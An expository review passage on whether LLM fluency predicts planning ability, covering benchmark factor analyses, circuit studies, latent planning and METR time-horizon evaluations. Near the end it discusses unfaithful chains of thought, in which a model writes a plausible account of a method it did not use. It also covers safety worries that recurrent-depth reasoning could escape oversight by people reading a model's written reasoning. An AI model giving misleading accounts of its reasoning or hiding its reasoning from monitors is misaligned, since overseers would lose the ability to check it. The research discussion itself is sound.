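Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sums of test scores with the greatest variance. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave positive weight to every test listed. The second, which captures the most variance left after removing the first, was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they did well at long practical tasks, such as office work in a simulated company and the factory-building game Factorio, and badly at video questions and the hardest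 mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

The post offers two explanations for the main dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve them all together because customers want all of them. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second dimension is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on practical coding work and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

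The second dimension matters more for planning than its size suggests, because the tests with high weights on it are closer to open-ended planning than mathematics questions are. Relying on the general score alone would underrate some models at these tasks and overrate others. The dimension may not be stable, because not every model had taken every test and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models.

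### Size, date and partial correlation

In a contingent world, fluency and planning could rise together because developers with large budgets improve both. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores correlate among models that are alike in some third respect, such as size. For scores x and y and a third quantity z, it is

r(xy given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

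Suppose that language and planning scores correlate at 0.68, and that each correlates at 0.8 with a model's scale, meaning its size and the computing power used to train it. Scale alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the scores. Among models of equal scale, the correlation would be (0.68 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.11, where 0.36 is the share of each score's variance that scale doesn't explain. Of two such models, the one with the higher language score would be only slightly more likely to have the higher planning score.

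The two figures of 0.8 are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them.

| Assumed correlation of each score with scale | Correlation between the scores at equal scale |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | −0.15 |

In data published by Burnell and colleagues, model size correlated at 0.49 with the language-modelling factor and at 0.51 with the reasoning factor. Controlling for size reduces the correlation between the two factors from 0.22 to −0.04, so models of equal size showed almost no link. Controlling for instruction tuning instead raises it to 0.57, because that training had pushed the two abilities in opposite directions. The answer depends on which models an evaluator compares, and with 29 models both estimates are rough.

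*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the effect of model size in a larger sample, using public models' scores on 19 reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, and the correlations for a few pairs of puzzles became slightly negative. The fall is substantial, but much smaller than the drop from 0.68 to 0.11 in the invented example.

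Kearns also argues that the general factor in studies like Ilić and Gignac's is largely a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 puzzles, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, and size predicted almost half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences the factors directly and scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In that model, the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

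This does not show that size caused the dominance. Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without the size term and obtained almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve alone was enough to break up the large factor, and the three new factors still tracked size. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size contributes to the correlations.

Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that tests whose results span many years will correlate strongly, because models released far apart rank in the same order on almost anything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed this effect by fitting a line through each test's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. Among 19 models and five tests, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance in the largest component fell from 90% to 77%.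 Release date therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tests, but not most of it. None of the five tests measured grammar or text prediction.

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. On four tests, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This fits the idea that training aimed at reasoning separates abilities that used to rise together. But the later group has only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm the change statistically.

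### The same pattern in 156 models, and in people

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used tests. Every test had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of them.

In the same paper, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology, including the card-sorting test that Baldo and colleagues had used with stroke patients. A model's average on the set correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard tests. But scores on one of the tests, which asks for the missing piece of a visual pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. With ten models neither figure is precise, but a strong general factor among popular tests doesn't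 guarantee that scores on a new kind of test will correlate with it.

People's test scores also rise together, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between tests of different abilities. For example, people with better verbal skills tend to have better spatial skills and memory. The general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores, well below the 65.6% and 75% in the large samples of language models.

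Ilić and Gignac suggest two reasons for the difference. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so chance affected the models' scores less. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities, with nothing on spatial skills. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests.

Psychologists have argued since 1904 about what the human general factor is. Charles Spearman, who discovered it, thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. On this account, the general factor is a useful summary of the scores but not an ability that anyone has. Krakauer applies the same distinction to language models, whose scores may correlate because the models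 learned from much the same text.

Evidence from brain damage shows that abilities can be separate even when their scores share a general factor. Verbal and reasoning scores correlate among healthy people, yet S.A., the patient who had lost nearly all grammar, solved more pattern problems than most people his age. Researchers could not have predicted this from healthy people's scores alone. Likewise, even if language and planning scores correlate strongly across models, a model with an unusual training history may not fit the pattern.

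### When nearly every model is fluent

Ceiling effects can hide a relationship. If most models score close to the maximum on a test, the small differences that remain are largely luck, and luck doesn't correlate with anything. Psychologists estimate the damage from each test's reliability, the share of the differences between its scores that reflects real differences in ability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

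If the true correlation between fluency and planning were 0.68, a researcher using a planning test with a reliability of 0.9 and a grammar test that almost every model passed, with a reliability of 0.25, would observe a correlation of about 0.32. The observed correlation would be weak because the grammar test failed to separate the models, so it would be little evidence about whether language and planning are related.

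*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with tests of general ability. About a dozen leading models took five general tests, covering knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems, and four agent tests, in which a model carries out many steps and reacts to the results. In one agent test, models fix real software faults, and another simulates customer service. The correlations between general and agent tests were weak, and most were negative.

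Scores on the general tests differed little between models. On two of them, most scores fell between 80 and 90, while scores on the test of fixing software ranged from around 20 to over 60. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on a broad knowledge exam, but their scores on the software test were spread over 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on school mathematics but fixed software about as well as two models that scored above 92 in mathematics.

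The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. All of the models were strong, so the comparison left out the large differences in ability that produce high correlations elsewhere. Qin and colleagues also took the general scores from each model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, and the agent scores from a version with further training. That training affects only the agent scores. The result applies best to using a base model's exam scores to predict how good an agent it will become.

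Qin and colleagues wrote planning questions that a base model can answer, to make better guesses possible. In one set, the model reads part of a software project's files and has to choose the correct plan for installing it. The wrong plans have steps reordered, missing or added, so they read about as well as the right one.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Chose the correct installation plan |
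|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 14% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3 | 28% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 76% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 36 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 57% |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 90% |

Three models of nearly the same size scored 14%, 28% and 72%, and the smallest Qwen model in the table beat Llama 4 Scout, which has 27 times as many parameters. Llama 4 Scout uses only 17 billion of them at a time, but that is still four times as many as the Qwen model has. Qin and colleagues think the main reason for these differences is training data, since some developers had included examples of agent work. If so, scale explains less of the differences in planning than it does in school exams, and the assumed correlation of 0.8 between planning and scale may be too high for recent models. Choosing a plan is also easier than making one, so the scores may overstate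 how well the models plan.

### Cognitive profiles of six systems

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to measure language and planning separately in the same systems. They wanted to help employers decide which tasks to give to AI. They assembled about 19,500 questions from existing tests, and two language models rated from 0 to 5 how much each question required each of 18 abilities. A statistical model then estimated each system's level on these abilities from which questions it answered correctly.

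The method resembles the item response theory that Huang and colleagues applied to planning, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Here the gap is the system's level minus the question's demand, called the margin. The estimates were 4.02 for language and 1.99 for action planning, and planning separated the strongest system from the rest.

With those two estimates, a question that demands language at level 2 and planning at level 3 gives a margin of 2.02 for language and −1.01 for planning. If strength in one ability could fully make up for weakness in the other, the chance of success would depend on the average margin, about 0.5, and would be 62%. If the weaker ability decided the outcome, the chance would be 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can be set anywhere between these two extremes. Settings closer to the second reduce how much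 good language skills help a system that plans badly.

The gap between 4.02 and 1.99 doesn't mean that the systems were twice as good at language as at planning, because each ability has its own scale, and Prunty and colleagues say that the same level on two abilities need not be equally hard. The language figure is also uncertain because of the ceiling effect. Every question required some language, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2, and almost none went above level 3. Since 4.02 is above the language demands of nearly every question, we can tell from the questions that the systems had enough language ability for the tasks, but not how much more they had.

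The planning estimate lies within the range of the questions, 94% of which demanded some planning. But planning is hard to isolate because questions that demand a lot of it usually demand a lot of other things too. When two demands always occur together, it is impossible to infer from the answers which one caused a failure. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged the abilities whose demands overlapped most, reducing 16 abilities to eight. Action planning is one of the merged groups. They had already dropped two of the original 18 abilities because the two raters disagreed about them. One was prospective memory, remembering to do something later, which is close to the ability that Shallice and Burgess's patients lacked on their errands in Lamb's Conduit Street.

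Six systems are too few to calculate a useful correlation between language and planning, so the profiles show that the two abilities differ in level, but not whether they rise together. About a tenth of the questions came from PlanBench, whose problems have a fixed set of moves, so a good planning score would be only weak evidence of ability in open-ended work.

### Grammar scores against planning scores

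None of these studies directly compares grammar and planning scores across many models, which would be the most direct way to find out whether fluency predicts planning. The closest is the appendix to Burnell and colleagues' paper, which lists the correlations between BLiMP scores and scores on each reasoning test.

| Reasoning test | Correlation with BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Closing a series of nested brackets | 0.60 |
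| Answering questions by deduction | 0.44 |
| Finding patterns in abstract symbols | 0.28 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.27 |
| School mathematics | 0.15 |
| Law school admission questions | 0.13 |
| Judging support for a legal argument | 0.05 |
| Finding patterns stated in ordinary language | −0.05 |

With 29 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and only those for the brackets and deduction tests do. The brackets test is also the most similar to grammar, because closing brackets in the right order, like matching verbs to nouns in a long sentence, depends more on structure than on meaning. The deduction result is harder to dismiss, because planning also involves drawing conclusions from stated facts. Grammar scores were poor predictors of results on the two mathematics tests, which take several steps to solve.

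These figures describe models from 2020 to early 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Nearly all current models would pass BLiMP, so repeating the comparison today would require a harder grammar test, perhaps in languages with little written text. It would also require planning problems with random names, so that knowledge of words could not raise both scores, and enough models of similar size and date to separate the effect of fluency from that of spending.

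## Inside the models: circuits, planning ahead and written reasoning, 2025 to 2026

Correlations across models can't show whether grammar and planning use the same machinery inside a single model. To find out, researchers can switch off any part of a model, rerun the same sentence, and switch the part back on.

### How researchers find a circuit

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word separately. Each component passes its output to later ones. A circuit is the smallest set of these connections that can do a given task without the rest of the model.

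Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for circuits in their 2025 study of formal and functional competence. One of their tasks is agreement between subject and verb. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record its score m, the probability it gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones.
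2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Record the score m₀ and save the activity of every component.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the activity outside the proposed circuit with the activity saved in step 2. Record the score m_C.

If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the model still prefers "are", even though nearly all of it is behaving as if there were only one key. The measure of success is called faithfulness:

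F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Suppose the scores are 0.9 for the original sentence, −0.8 for the altered one and 0.65 for the circuit. Then F is 1.45 / 1.7, or about 0.85, the level Hanna and colleagues required. To reach it, they estimated the importance of every connection and added the most important first.

Researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on a similar sentence because setting it to zero gives the rest of the model an input unlike any it received in training. The model's performance could then fall even if the component had nothing to do with the task. Damaging a component also shows only that it is necessary, whereas a circuit must be sufficient as well.

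### Grammar circuits compared with other circuits

Hanna and colleagues identified circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested formal competence, such as giving the plural of an invented word like "trult". The other five tested functional competence, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box. The circuits used between 0.71% of a model's connections, for agreement, and 3.00%, for recalling the colours of objects.

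They then compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how much of the model's performance on one task remains when only the circuit for another task is left intact.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
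| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The grammar circuits overlap with one another barely more than they overlap with the functional circuits. By this measure, the models have nothing like the brain's language network, which responds to both grammar and word meanings. The two groups do separate on cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task can perform another. A grammar circuit recovers little of the model's performance on another grammar task, and almost none of its performance on a functional task. The formal tasks grouped together even more clearly when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons.

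The measures disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is 20 out of 180, or 0.11, whichever 20 they share. Each circuit can do part of the other's job if those 20 carry the signal that the subject is plural, but not if they do general work that every task needs. Much of the overlap was general, since every circuit in the study included all of the model's MLPs. Hanna and colleagues therefore consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity, although a circuit can score well on another task because it happens to leave out components that work against the right answer.

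None of the ten tasks tests planning. The closest is keeping track of objects in boxes, because a planner also has to know where everything is after each move. The five models scored between 42% and 99% on that task, but between 92% and 98% on subject-verb agreement. The model that scored 42% on the boxes scored 95% on agreement. This fits the finding that the circuits differ, and again, nearly equal grammar scores did not predict performance on a skill that planning needs.

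### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model that produces one word at a time can plan ahead, because a poet who doesn't think about the last word of a line until reaching it may find that no rhyme fits.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a stand-in for the model's MLPs with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then checked the results by changing the same activity in the real model.

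After the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic wrote that its team had expected the model to work word by word "without much forethought".

Those features also shaped the words in between. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different middle for the line, one that could lead to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the model became likely to end on "green", but only if they made the change at the line break. In 25 other poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant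 and green."

This is strong evidence that a next-word predictor can choose an end point and write towards it. It is less clear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their tools gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed much simpler techniques for detecting this kind of planning.

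### "A" or "an"

Grammar sometimes requires a writer to look ahead. One of Anthropic's researchers gave an example in the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. If a model is asked what to call someone who studies the stars, it should answer "An astronomer". It needs some idea of the second word to choose "An" over "A". Training on next-word prediction therefore rewards looking one word ahead.

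Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested for latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write down, in the Qwen-3 family of open models, comparing sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Under their strict definition, the model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit.

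Earlier studies often counted a model as planning if a researcher could read a future word from its activity. Hanna and Ameisen object that a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable but does not plan. Similarly, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but that representation does not affect the next word, because the model would write "is" anyway.

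Their main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the process runs roughly like this:

1. At the word "is", features for accounting become active.
2. They activate features that make the word "accountant" more likely.
3. Together these activate features that favour "an" over "a".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

To check that the accountant features cause the "an", Hanna and Ameisen set features of this kind to zero in cases that the model had got right, and it did worse on "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases that the model had got wrong, it chose "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", which is the more common article and so the model's default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

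The evidence counts against two explanations of the result that don't involve planning. One is that the accountant features directly favour "an" because the two words often occur together. But boosting those features did much less when the researchers blocked the intermediate features from responding, so most of the effect passes through the third step. The other is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit. That can't explain a second task, which begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". To write "is", the model has to work out that one dog remains, and it wouldn't have stored "is 1 dog left" as a phrase.

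The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose "an" correctly some of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The smaller models could calculate how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their problem was not a lack of knowledge.

A model that cannot look one word ahead makes grammatical mistakes here, so an evaluator could infer some planning from perfect grammar, but only a word or two ahead.

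### Why the planning stays short

Hanna and Ameisen next had the Qwen models complete 985 couplets. The largest produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted, but usually without planning the rhyming word in advance. In one couplet, whose first line ended in "stayed", the model began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line made it attend to "stayed", retrieve its sound and finish with "laid".

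At the end of the first line, the researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets, so those features do influence the ending. But the altered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did, as they should have if the models had been working backwards from the ending.

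For a few couplets, the models had features for a specific upcoming word. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features while the models continued children's stories, the larger models sometimes adjusted the preceding words to make a phrase such as "in the night". This planning spanned a few words and was rare.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons for this. Working backwards requires a different mechanism for each kind of goal, so a model first improves its predictions in easier ways. Training on text also doesn't expose a model to the consequences of poor planning. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", training gives it the correct "an" instead, so it never has to finish a sentence it started badly. Reinforcement learning does make a model continue from its own mistakes. If they are right, the training that made reasoning models good at puzzles should also strengthen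 planning that the model doesn't write down, though they did not test this.

The longest of these plans covers one line of verse. In the sliding-tile puzzles of October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out correct solutions to boards that needed at least 60 moves.

### What a model can do without writing its steps

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains why models write their reasoning down. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, too little to solve a complex problem. But it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there.

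To measure how much a model can do without this aid, testers forbid the chain of thought and require an immediate answer. They express the result as a time horizon, the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a horizon in competition mathematics of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

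*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range, with 37 tests. It estimates a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail much longer problems. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, leaving too few failures to show where its ability runs out. A curve fitted to the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours. When the testers added ten imaginary tests with problems that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. A reader of the post questioned the assumption, and the testers agreed that the lack of long problems was a big limitation.

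The results for single tests are more informative about planning than the overall figure.

| Test, answered without written steps | Correct | Human time for problems solved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 100% | too few failures to estimate |
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Tower of London | 70% | 17 seconds |
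| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 15% | 15 seconds |

On the Tower of London, a disk puzzle that psychologists use to test planning, Astra's horizon without written steps was 17 seconds, compared with 24 minutes in mathematics. Human time is a rough scale for this comparison, since people spend many minutes writing out algebra, but the gap is large and appears in most of the puzzles in the table. Astra perfectly followed chains of up to ten look-ups, where each step determines the next. The puzzles it did poorly on require choosing among several possible steps and abandoning those that fail, the part of planning that a classical planner does by search.

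The limit on silent computation may be changing. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* (Hashim and Kahn, September 2026) described reports that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture, recurrent depth, which would let a model do more rounds of computation before it writes the next word. Safety researchers worried that people could no longer follow such a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

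### Whether the written steps carry the plan

If a model's plan is in its written steps, the model should do worse without them, and the steps should match the computation that produces the answer. Models clearly do worse without them on long problems. It is harder to establish whether the steps match the computation, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled".

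Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic didn't match how it had computed the answer. The model added 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other produced the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, the latter by imitating explanations in its training text. The example shows that a model can write a fluent and plausible account of a procedure it did not use. Claude wrote this account after answering, so the example doesn't show that steps written beforehand are equally misleading.

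Meaningless text can also improve a model's answers. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought, the testers added a row of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of each question. Adding 500 numbers raised Astra's score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, so they probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute before answering. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought could therefore come from its length rather than its content. But the filler made no difference on tests that Astra had already mastered, and it lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning.

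The AI Security Institute gave models instructions that constrained their chains of thought. Astra followed them in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, but this control diminished significantly over longer stretches of reasoning. A model that can reword its reasoning on instruction probably doesn't depend much on the exact words, so losing that ability over longer stretches probably means that the reasoning has come to depend on them.

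The sliding-tile experiments support the same conclusion, since GPT-5-Thinking kept returning to earlier positions when it had no record of them. Most plausibly, a model can work out a short plan without writing it down, and write something only loosely related to it, but needs the written record for a long plan.

### Chain of thought and inner speech

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares a chain of thought to a child talking through a jigsaw, starting from Plato's description of thought as a conversation that the soul has with itself. Buckner suggests that a language model is a poor candidate for a whole mind but a good one for the role that inner speech plays in people.

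Buckner draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who listed six things that language does for a thinker. It extends memory, simplifies the surroundings by labelling what matters, coordinates plans, passes on others' solutions, directs attention, and provides symbols to rearrange. A chain of thought does several of these for a model. A written record of each block's position extends its memory, and a list of subgoals coordinates its plan.

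Buckner also gives examples of language helping planners that have other parts. In a Google robot system, separate programs used plain English to describe the scene and report whether each action had succeeded, and a language model used these reports to choose the next step. When a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed looking for a lighter one. Another system, Tree of Thoughts, had GPT-4 propose several partial solutions in words, judge them and pursue the promising ones. This raised GPT-4's success rate from 7.3% to 74% on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. The proposals were in language, but much of the gain came from a search procedure like those in classical planners.

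People who repeat "Monday" to suppress inner speech while solving the Tower of London do slightly worse or no worse, and Astra still solves 70% of its Tower of London problems without written steps. In both cases, language seems to help with planning but not to be the only medium in which planning can happen.

The parallel between people and language models is limited. The planning experiments give no evidence that repeating a meaningless word helps people think, except perhaps by making them start sooner, whereas meaningless numbers greatly improved Astra's performance in mathematics. People who report little inner speech can switch between tasks as well as others by using their fingers or some other substitute, but a language model working without tools has only its silent computation and its text.

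The silent part doesn't seem to use any particular human language either. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active each time, and the model answered in the language of the question. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made it give synonyms in all three languages. English still had some priority as the default for output. In Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task, where the model has to choose between *el* and *la*, the features for the planned word responded to the word in English, which has no grammatical gender.

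This partly answers the question of whether models plan in language. Over a few words they plan with concepts that several languages share, and over many steps they rely on text. But text alone doesn't supply the plan, because something still has to determine which step to write next. Buckner thought that language models trained only to predict text lacked the control needed to stabilise plans with many steps, but allowed that newer systems might differ. *LongCoT*, a set of 2,500 problems in fields such as chemistry and chess, tests the ability to manage a long chain of thought separately. Each step in its problems is manageable alone, so models that fail have usually mismanaged the sequence of steps.

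## Open-ended planning and design in 2026

The sliding puzzles that GPT-6 Astra solved had fixed moves and an answer that a program could check. Open-ended work lacks one or both of these. In 2026, several organisations tested the leading models on such work, and the models mostly did worse than they had on puzzles, mathematics and code.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, states a model's ability in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

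1. METR pays people to do each task and times them. They have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
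3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time and p is the chance of success:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.7. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a 4-hour task. A 1-hour task is two halvings shorter, so the chance is σ(1.4), or 80%, and the agent's 80% time horizon is 1 hour. On a 16-hour task the chance is 20%.

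A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular 4-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and solved the rest some of the time. Factors other than length therefore affect how hard a task is for a model.

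The tasks in the original suite are self-contained, with precise instructions and a program that scores the result. Debugging a system is more open-ended than stacking blocks because the agent has to find its own steps, but the agent never has to decide what counts as success. METR says that most jobs are messier, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's daily work.

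Equal proportional gains in an AI system's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human time. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

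ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the individual horizons were less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

### The update of 20 November 2026

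By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models' abilities. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled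 about every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year.

The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because timing several skilled people on a week-long job is slow and expensive. If the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true value of a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would change the date when models reached a given level by only about four months.

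### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR's judgment tasks have no program to score them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. This involves picking an ability worth measuring, inventing tasks that require it, and foreseeing how a model might pass without having it. Many different designs could be good, and METR's researchers judged them.

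They judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It also says that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements seem to conflict, but Faisal reports more narrowly that no design was good enough for METR to use, which leaves room for a promising design that still needed too much repair. On either account, the models improved over the year but produced nothing that METR would use as it stood.

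The result lacks a comparison with people. Most first proposals from human researchers may also be unusable, and a fair test would have the same judges rate designs by models and capable newcomers without knowing who wrote which. Without that comparison, the result shows how far the models are from being useful to METR, which is a high standard, but is weaker evidence of how far they are from an ordinary person.

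The other task, in which models scored philosophical arguments, does have a human comparison, and Newsroom America reports that the models fell short of human performance. METR had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its checks of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Scoring an argument is not planning, since it doesn't require finding a sequence of actions, but an open-ended planner needs that skill whenever it has to choose between two approaches that both sound reasonable. The task is also short, so a model's poor performance can't be explained by losing its way in a long project.

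METR had seen similar weaknesses in June. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, where METR had defined success, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. In the same round of tests, METR gave it a more open-ended research task, where the model had to help define success. It made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

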